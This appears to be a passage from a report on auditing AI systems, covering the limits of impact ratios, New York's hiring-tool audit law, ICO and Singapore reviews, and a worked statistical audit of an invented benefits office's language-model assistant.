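The ratio has limits as a measure of bias. It doesn't show how many people it is based on. If the tool had selected 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The ratio can also hide differences in rejection rates. A tool that passes 98% of men and 96% of women has a ratio of 0.98, yet it rejects women twice as often.

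An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a gap at one of them. If one employer selects 30% of men and 15% of women, and another of the same size selects 30% of both, their combined ratio is 0.75, although the first employer's own ratio is 0.50. A ratio of 0.70 may come from the tool, differences in qualifications or who applied, so the auditor also needs a paired test and a review of the selection rules to look for the cause. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability, both of which feature in the lawsuit against Workday.

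The ratio doesn't measure hallucination or outdated data. Suppose the tool wrongly states that one in ten otherwise successful applicants lacks a required licence, and makes this mistake equally often for men and women. The selection rates fall from 30% and 21% to 27% and 18.9%, but the ratio stays at 0.70. The same would happen if the tool rejected people for lacking a licence that the state no longer requires.

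The law may not cover some generative AI. It applies to tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assist or replace a person's decision. It could cover a model that rates résumés from 1 to 5 but might not cover one that only summarises each résumé. A summary that leaves out one group's achievements can also keep people from getting interviews.

### How the New York law worked in practice

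For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools did not substantially assist decisions. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

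Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. The tools may have had small gaps between groups, but employers with worse results had a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it. The published ratios therefore can't show how fair hiring tools in New York are in general.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found New York City's enforcement ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about automated hiring tools. When the auditors made test calls to the city's information line, operators sent three quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

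The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors could not confirm these cases because they, too, had limited information about how each company used its tools, but the difference suggests that the department's review missed a lot.

Complaints are a poor way to enforce a law like this because rejected applicants may not know that a tool was involved. A regulator could instead require every large employer to state whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. These statements would help explain why the other 373 employers were silent.

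### Two reviews with a wider scope

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools and published its findings in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Unlike the students in New York, its auditors could question the companies and inspect their practices. They found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, some guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names, and some collected far more personal information than they needed.

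The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted or partly accepted all of them. Some providers used the guesses about candidates to monitor their tools for bias, but the ICO considered such data too inaccurate for that purpose. If a company's guesses put many candidates in the wrong group, a real gap between groups looks smaller, which could falsely reassure the company.

The ICO's audits focused on data protection, so they did not measure how often the tools made false statements about candidates. Accepting a recommendation only commits an organisation to change. The strongest evidence that it had changed would be a second audit that retested the tools.

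Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot dealt more directly with generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's media and technology regulator paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing companies. They published the main report in May 2025. One of the applications summarised medical reports at a hospital.

In the pilot, deciding what to test was difficult because the important risks depended on how each system was used. None of the organisations could count on having suitable test data, so people had to create realistic and unusual cases, often with help from AI. Testing only the final output was sometimes not enough, and checking intermediate steps, such as the retrieved documents, helped to locate faults. The report recommended using automated graders cautiously, and only after comparing them with human judgements.

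These lessons are consistent with the experiments on retrieval and automated graders. However, the participants volunteered, each pair chose its own tests, and the main report gives lessons rather than a common error rate. The pilot shows that outside testers can examine deployed applications in a few months, but it can't show how safe such applications usually are or whether the organisations' customers got better answers afterwards.

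### Protection or paperwork

Critics of AI audits have a strong case in New York. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that New York's audit law had not created an effective auditing system. The law left important terms unclear, so vendors, employers and auditors could interpret them for themselves. The employer or vendor also usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may hesitate to risk losing a client over a disputed definition.

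Many criteria also test documentation more than results. *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests yes/no checks for Article 15, including whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented. A system that gets 40% of its answers wrong would pass that check if its provider had documented the error rate. Similarly, an auditor who only confirms that an organisation monitors its hallucination rate could approve any rate, however high.

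Documentation costs money too. The European Parliament and Council said they changed the AI Act partly because the compliance burden was heavier than expected. They attributed this partly to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Companies were preparing for tests whose details nobody had settled, which is a better reason to delay the requirements than to consider them useless.

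Defenders of audits can point to the ICO, whose auditors found discriminatory filters and got companies to agree to changes. Records may also become useful later, as the agreement on AI use did in the Deloitte case and the saved prompts did in Facchini's repeated audit.

Even New York's law has had some use. Because it requires publication, Wright and colleagues could count the published audits, and the Comptroller could hold the department to its duty under the law. Counting published audits may also miss some benefits. If an employer abandons a biased tool because an audit is due, applicants gain but no report appears. Nobody knows how often that happens, and outsiders couldn't tell such an employer from one that hid a bad result.

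None of the reviews in New York, Britain or Singapore measured whether people were treated better afterwards. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the New York law, as the city enforced it, gave applicants little protection, while inspectors with access and a regulator's authority found real faults. It doesn't show whether audits work in general.

An organisation can check for itself whether the repairs an audit recommends have worked. A benefits office, for example, can compare 500 of its letters with the current rules before the audit and again after the repairs. At four minutes a letter, each check would take a caseworker about 33 hours. If 25 letters were wrong the first time and 24 the second, the repairs have made no detectable difference, however complete the audit file is. If the number falls to 5, the auditor has evidence that fewer applicants are getting wrong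 letters, which a policy document could not provide.

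## An audit worked through with numbers

A benefits office uses an assistant built on a rented language model. Each month the assistant drafts about 35,000 answers to eligibility questions and 15,000 case summaries, for a total of 50,000 outputs. A caseworker checks each draft before it goes to an applicant or into a case file. The office, the assistant and all results are invented, but the formulas and the named studies are real.

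Similar tools are already in use. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that helped caseworkers with programmes such as Medicaid and SNAP during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that American states are increasingly using AI for such work, while advocates warn there is little evidence of safeguards.

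### Scope and evidence

The audit covers the drafts, the document store and the caseworkers' review, but not the separate program that calculates payments. The auditor requests the following.

| Request | Use |
|---|---|
| Instructions and settings, with every change since launch | Test under the conditions that users get |
| The document store, with the dates each document was in force | Find superseded rules |
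| A log of each question, retrieved text, draft, model version and time | Draw samples and trace errors |
| A log of caseworkers' edits and the time each draft stayed open | See what the review changes |
| The code and run logs of the program that updates the document store | Check that updates really happen |
| The vendor's contract and notices of model changes | Judge how long the results will last |
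| Complaints and appeals | Choose test questions |

Run logs matter because a design document only describes what should happen. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited a companion chatbot that they had run for a month with nine colleagues. Two of its three layers of memory were supposed to merge similar observations and increase the confidence assigned to them. This never happened, because the software compared entries by splitting them at spaces, and the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. The colleagues still rated the chatbot's memory at or above the midpoint of the scale. A benefits office could likewise have a written update procedure and satisfied users even though its update program has failed every night since August.

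Next, the office's managers decide how much error they will tolerate for each risk and explain their choices. They do this before testing so that nobody can set a limit just above the error the tests find.

The office needs its own error limits for drafts because SNAP's official threshold is based on the dollar amount of errors, not their number. According to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), from October 2027 states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The rate is the total amount overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. In the 2024 fiscal year, errors of up to $56 didn't count. Suppose 100 households should each receive $200, and six of them receive $60 too little. Six per cent of the payments are wrong, but the payment error rate is only 1.8%.

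| Risk | What the auditor counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Drafts with an invented statement that could change a decision or payment | 3% |
| Unsupported detail | Case summaries with any statement that the case file doesn't support | 8% |
| Bias | Gap in correct answers between two groups in paired cases | 1 percentage point |
| Outdated data | Recent rule changes for which the assistant gives the old rule | 3 of 60 |
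| Errors after review | Drafts that still contain a hallucination or an outdated statement | 250 a month |

Most of these results will be estimates with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The auditor concludes that the office met the limit if the whole interval is below it, and that the office breached the limit if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the limit, the auditor can't conclude either.

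The office also has to keep the model version the same throughout the tests, so it asks the vendor for a dated version instead of an alias, a general name that the provider redirects to newer models. Four of the six firms whose documents Facchini read use aliases. The auditor logs the version reported with each response and finishes the tests within two weeks.

In Facchini's study, every model judged the startup pitches in the same order, so Facchini couldn't separate the effect of a pitch from a change in the model during the run. The auditor avoids this by shuffling the test cases. In one of the study's runs, answers that broke the required format were more common for some kinds of founder, so discarding them would have distorted the result. The auditor therefore decides in advance how to score such answers.

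### Hallucinations in 300 drafts

The auditor draws 300 drafts at random from November's log, as they were before any caseworker edited them. Two people who know the rules check each draft against the case file and current policy, and a third settles disagreements.

Suppose they found no hallucinations. The true rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is r, the chance that all 300 drafts are free of hallucinations is (1 − r)^300, which falls to 5% when r is 0.99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the general formula for a sample of n with no errors:

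upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A good approximation is 3 ÷ n, which here is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it because a side effect that nobody saw in a trial may still exist, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For this office, a rate of 1% would mean 500 hallucinations a month.

The checkers find hallucinations that could change a decision or payment in six of the 300 drafts, or 2%. The 95% interval is about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 4.3%, a sample of this size would contain six or fewer such drafts only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.7%, the sample would contain six or more about as rarely. The office may therefore be producing between about 370 and 2,150 of these drafts a month, with 1,000 as the best estimate.

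The estimate is below the 3% limit, but the interval includes 3%, so the audit doesn't settle whether the true rate is below the limit. If the true rate were exactly 3%, about one sample in five would contain six or fewer hallucinations. If the true rate were 2%, the auditor would need about 1,600 drafts to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below the limit. Checking that many at ten minutes each would take one person about 270 hours.

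The checkers also find outdated statements in four other drafts, or 1.3%. The auditor counts these separately because they have different causes and repairs.

### Correcting an automated grader

Only about 90 of the 300 drafts are case summaries, and checking one against a long case file takes 20 minutes. The auditor therefore tries an automated grader, which flags a summary if it contains any added or altered detail, however minor, that the case file doesn't support. It flags 400 of 4,000 summaries, or 10%.

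The error rate isn't 10%, because the grader misses some faulty summaries and flags some sound ones. To measure both kinds of mistake, the auditor compares its verdicts with human labels on 100 faulty and 200 sound summaries. The grader flags 90 of the faulty ones, so its sensitivity is 90%, and passes 190 of the sound ones, so its specificity is 95%. (Finding 100 faulty summaries could mean reading about 1,700. Planting errors in sound ones is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to detect.)

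Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the flag rate with a formula from 1978:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this case, that is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.05 ÷ 0.85, which is about 5.9%. As a check, if 235 of the 4,000 summaries are faulty, the grader flags about 212 of them. It also flags 5% of the 3,765 sound ones, or 188, for a total of 400, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms. This grader's flag rate overstates the error rate when fewer than a third of the summaries are faulty and understates it when more are.

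The 5.9% is consistent with the 2% from the hand check because the grader counts trivial errors, such as a wrong street number, while the checkers counted only hallucinations that could change a decision or payment.

Lee and colleagues also provide an interval that allows for uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Here it runs from about 2% to 9%, which includes the 8% limit. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 sound summaries with human labels. Grading ten times as many summaries would barely narrow the interval, but labelling 1,000 sound ones would narrow it to a range of 4.0% to 7.8% if the measured rates stayed the same.

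The grader may not be worth using. If people checked 300 random summaries without it, the margin of error would be about ±2.7 percentage points, compared with ±3.7 with the grader. A grader with a specificity of 99% would reduce the margin to about ±2 points. The auditor can do this calculation after a small trial, before paying for a large one.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, offer a direct test of whether an error rate is below a limit. They first work out how many summaries the grader would flag if the true rate were exactly at the limit:

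expected flag rate = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × limit

For the office, this is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.08, or 11.8%. They then subtract a margin for chance. If the auditor treated the grader's sensitivity and specificity as exact, the cut-off would be 11.0%, and the summaries would pass with their observed flag rate of 10%. Allowing for uncertainty in those two figures lowers the cut-off to 9.3%, so the summaries fail.

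A grader's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a perfect grader scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B.

Suppose the vendor replaces the office's model and the grader's specificity on the new drafts is 92%. A flag rate of 10% would then mean a true rate of 2.4%, but an auditor who still used the old specificity would report 5.9%. People therefore need to label new summaries after every model change.

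### Bias in 400 paired cases

For the paired test, the auditor writes 400 different cases about households that all qualify for SNAP. The assistant receives each case twice, once with a name common among Hispanic applicants and once with a name common among non-Hispanic White applicants. The auditor uses 20 names per group and records whether each draft tells the applicant that they qualify.

| Result | Pairs |
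|---|---|
| Same result for both names | 358 |
| Correct only for the White applicant | 30 |
| Correct only for the Hispanic applicant | 12 |

McNemar's test uses only the 42 pairs with different results. If the names made no difference, about half of those pairs would favour each group. With b pairs favouring one group and c favouring the other, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here the test statistic is 18² ÷ 42, or 7.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. If names had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 200 tests. An exact calculation, which is safer when few pairs differ, gives 0.008. If the auditor tests five group markers, a common correction lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and both p-values are still below it.

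The gap is 18 ÷ 400, or 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 7.6. The whole interval is above the one-point limit, so the office breached the limit. However, a test of this size had almost no chance of showing that the office met it. Even if the 42 pairs had split evenly, the margin of error would have been about three points. Reducing it to one point would take about 4,000 pairs. The auditor should work out the required number of pairs when the managers set the limit.

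A small p-value doesn't mean a large harm. If 40,000 pairs included 2,050 that favoured one group and 1,900 that favoured the other, the p-value would be 0.017, but the gap would be less than 0.4 percentage points. If 60 pairs included nine that favoured one group and three that favoured the other, the p-value would be 0.08, but the gap would be ten points.

The harm depends on what differs and how many people it affects. If 4,000 qualifying Hispanic applicants ask the office about eligibility each month, a 4.5-point gap means about 180 more of them get a wrong draft than if they had White applicants' names. The same gap in how often drafts begin with a friendly greeting would matter much less.

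McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the auditor had written only 40 cases and run each pair ten times. One unusual detail in a case could produce the same unequal result in all ten runs, and the formula would count it as ten separate pieces of evidence. A rough correction is:

effective number of pairs = total pairs ÷ (1 + (runs per case − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between runs of the same case is 0.5, the 400 pairs are equivalent to about 73 independent pairs (400 ÷ 5.5). Dividing the test statistic by 5.5 lowers it from 7.7 to 1.4 and raises the p-value to about 0.24.

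This correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error for DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the correlation between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error.

Repeated runs still help by averaging out random variation in the answers. In one of Miller's examples, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and answering it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. So once the auditor has a few runs per case, money is better spent on new cases. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

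The same problem arises with names, as it did in Facchini's study. The benefits auditor should therefore repeat the analysis by name, in case three of the 40 names account for the whole gap.

### Sixty rule changes

The office's policy team lists all 60 changes to eligibility rules, limits and deadlines from the past two years. The auditor asks about each change twice, first without a date, as most applicants would, and then with one, as in "What is the gross income limit for one person in November 2026?"

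The assistant gives the current rule for 46 of the 60 changes, whichever way the question is worded. It gives the old rule under both wordings for eight changes, and only under the undated wording for the other six. That makes 22 outdated answers out of 120, but the two answers about each change are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions instead of single wordings. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

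The auditor counts rules instead of answers. The assistant gave the old version of 14 of the 60 rules at least once, far more than the limit of three. Because the list covers every change in the period, this result has no sampling error, although a second run could differ slightly. The auditor needs an interval only to predict how often the assistant would give the old version of a rule after future changes. If future changes resemble past ones, that interval is about 14% to 35% of rules.

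The log of retrieved text shows where each old rule probably came from.

| Text the model received | Rules answered with the old version | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule only | 7 | Document store |
| Old and current rules | 3 | Document store, which should not offer both |
| Current rule only | 1 | Model's memory |
| Neither | 3 | Model's memory, after a failed search |

To test this diagnosis, the auditor removes the old pages from a copy of the document store, adds any missing current ones, and asks the questions again several times. Nine of the ten errors linked to the store disappear. The tenth remains because the old rule was also in the model's training data, and the model sometimes uses it instead of the text it is given.

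The auditor then switches retrieval off and asks all the questions again. The model gives the old version of 38 of the 60 rules. The document store therefore prevents most of the errors the model would make from memory, but the model is likely to give an outdated answer whenever a search fails.

### Seeded errors and residual risk

All these results describe drafts before review. To estimate how many errors remain afterwards, the auditor needs to know how many the caseworkers catch.

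The auditor first checks whether the caseworkers have enough time to review the drafts. Six caseworkers who each spend 150 hours a month on reviews have 65 seconds per draft. Chohlas-Wood cites a case study in which experienced caseworkers took just under five minutes to check only the income in a case. Checking a whole case takes more work than checking a draft answer, but 65 seconds leaves little time to open the case file.

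Over four weeks, the auditor plants errors in 175 drafts. The caseworkers know about the test but not which drafts contain errors. A supervisor keeps the list and stops any planted error the caseworkers miss before it reaches an applicant or a case file.

The planted errors should resemble those the assistant makes. *Counting the Bandages* used figures from the wrong period or company and figures with transposed digits. The equivalents for a benefits office are last year's income limit, another state's limit, and $1,279 instead of $1,729. The errors should also be worded as confidently as the rest of the draft, because chatbots often give wrong information about benefits in a confident tone, as Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* notes.

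Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together, the reviewers caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. People may catch more omissions, but an auditor who plants only false statements won't learn whether they do.

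| Planted error | Drafts | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Outdated rule | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Omission | 25 | 8 | 32% |

The residual risk follows from the error rate and the catch rate:

errors left per month = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

For hallucinations, this is 50,000 × 0.02 × 0.30, or 300 a month. For outdated statements, it is 50,000 × 0.0133 × 0.60, or about 400. Outdated statements are less common than hallucinations in the drafts, but caseworkers miss more of them. The total is about 700 a month, with a rough 95% interval of 350 to 1,400, so the office exceeded its limit of 250. The total excludes omissions because they weren't counted in the check of 300 drafts.

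Auditors can check these catch rates against the edit log. If the rates are right, caseworkers would correct about 970 drafts with hallucinations or outdated statements in a normal month. If the log contains only 200 such corrections, caseworkers were probably more careful during the test than they usually are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison, because a reviewer who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't really reviewing it.

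The edit log also helps explain why caseworkers miss errors. In Biro's trial of AI-drafted replies to patients, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports. Caseworkers at the benefits office who do the same may not be reading closely. Those who improve the wording but leave the old income limit in place probably need the current table beside the draft.

### Findings and opinion

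The auditor grades a finding high if the office breached a limit and people could lose benefits as a result. Open questions get a medium grade if the errors could affect benefits and a low grade otherwise.

| Area | Result | Limit | Conclusion | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2% (0.7% to 4.3%) | 3% | Open | Medium |
| Unsupported detail | 5.9% (2% to 9%) | 8% | Open | Low |
| Bias | 4.5 points (1.4 to 7.6) | 1 point | Breached | High |
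| Outdated data | 14 of 60 rules | 3 of 60 | Breached | High |
| Errors after review | 700 a month (350 to 1,400) | 250 a month | Breached | High |

Each finding has five parts. The one on outdated data could read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The assistant should give the old version of no more than 3 of the 60 rules changed in the past two years. Managers approved this limit in October 2026, and it is consistent with COSO's advice to check that sources are current. |
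| Condition | In tests on a fixed model version in late November 2026, the assistant gave the old version of 14 rules in at least one of two wordings. |
| Cause | For ten of the rules, the document store supplied a superseded page. Nobody is responsible for removing such pages. For the other four, the model relied on its memory. |
| Effect | About 670 drafts a month contain an outdated statement, and caseworkers miss about 400 of them. Some applicants may not claim benefits they are entitled to. |
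| Action | By 31 December, the policy manager removes superseded pages from current searches and appoints someone to do this after every rule change. By 31 January, the IT manager adds software that compares figures in drafts with the current tables. |

To reduce the errors that remain after review, the office could hire more caseworkers or direct the existing ones to the riskiest drafts. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP case reviews, choosing cases by statistical risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags that pointed to specific discrepancies. But the simulation assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and AI's real performance on this task is largely unproven. The office should test such a tool with planted errors before relying on it.

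In the auditor's opinion, the office's controls do not keep bias, outdated data or errors remaining after review within the limits the office set. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether hallucinations are within their limit. The opinion applies only to the tested model version, instructions and document store. The auditor recommends that caseworkers answer eligibility questions without the assistant until the repairs are complete. They can keep using it for case summaries if they check every amount and date against the case file.

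Practitioners interviewed by Park and colleagues wanted to know what an audit had covered, how it had produced its findings, and whether a failure could still be reproduced after a fix. The auditor therefore keeps the prompts and responses from every test, including tests that found nothing, together with every human label and planted error.

After the repairs, the auditor asks about the same 60 rules again and compares the results with McNemar's test. Suppose the assistant now answers correctly on 12 of the 14 rules it had got wrong, but gives the old version of one it had got right. The statistic is (12 − 1)² ÷ 13, or 9.3, and the p-value is about 0.002, so chance is a poor explanation for the improvement. The assistant now gets three rules wrong, which just meets the office's limit.

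The opinion also lists the events that require a retest.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a redirect to another model | All tests, with new human labels for the grader |
| Change to the instructions or search settings | The paired cases, the rule questions and a new sample of drafts |
| New SNAP limits on 1 October, or any other rule change | Questions about the changed rules, on the day they take effect |
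| Change in the number of reviewers or in their workload | The planted errors |
| Six or more drafts with hallucinations in a monthly sample of 100 | The check of 300 drafts |

The threshold of six in the last row balances false alarms against missed problems. If the true rate stays at 2%, a sample of 100 will contain six or more such drafts about 1.6% of the time, or roughly once in five years of monthly checks. If the rate rises to 6%, each monthly check has a 56% chance of triggering a retest, and the chance of at least one retest within three months is about 91%.
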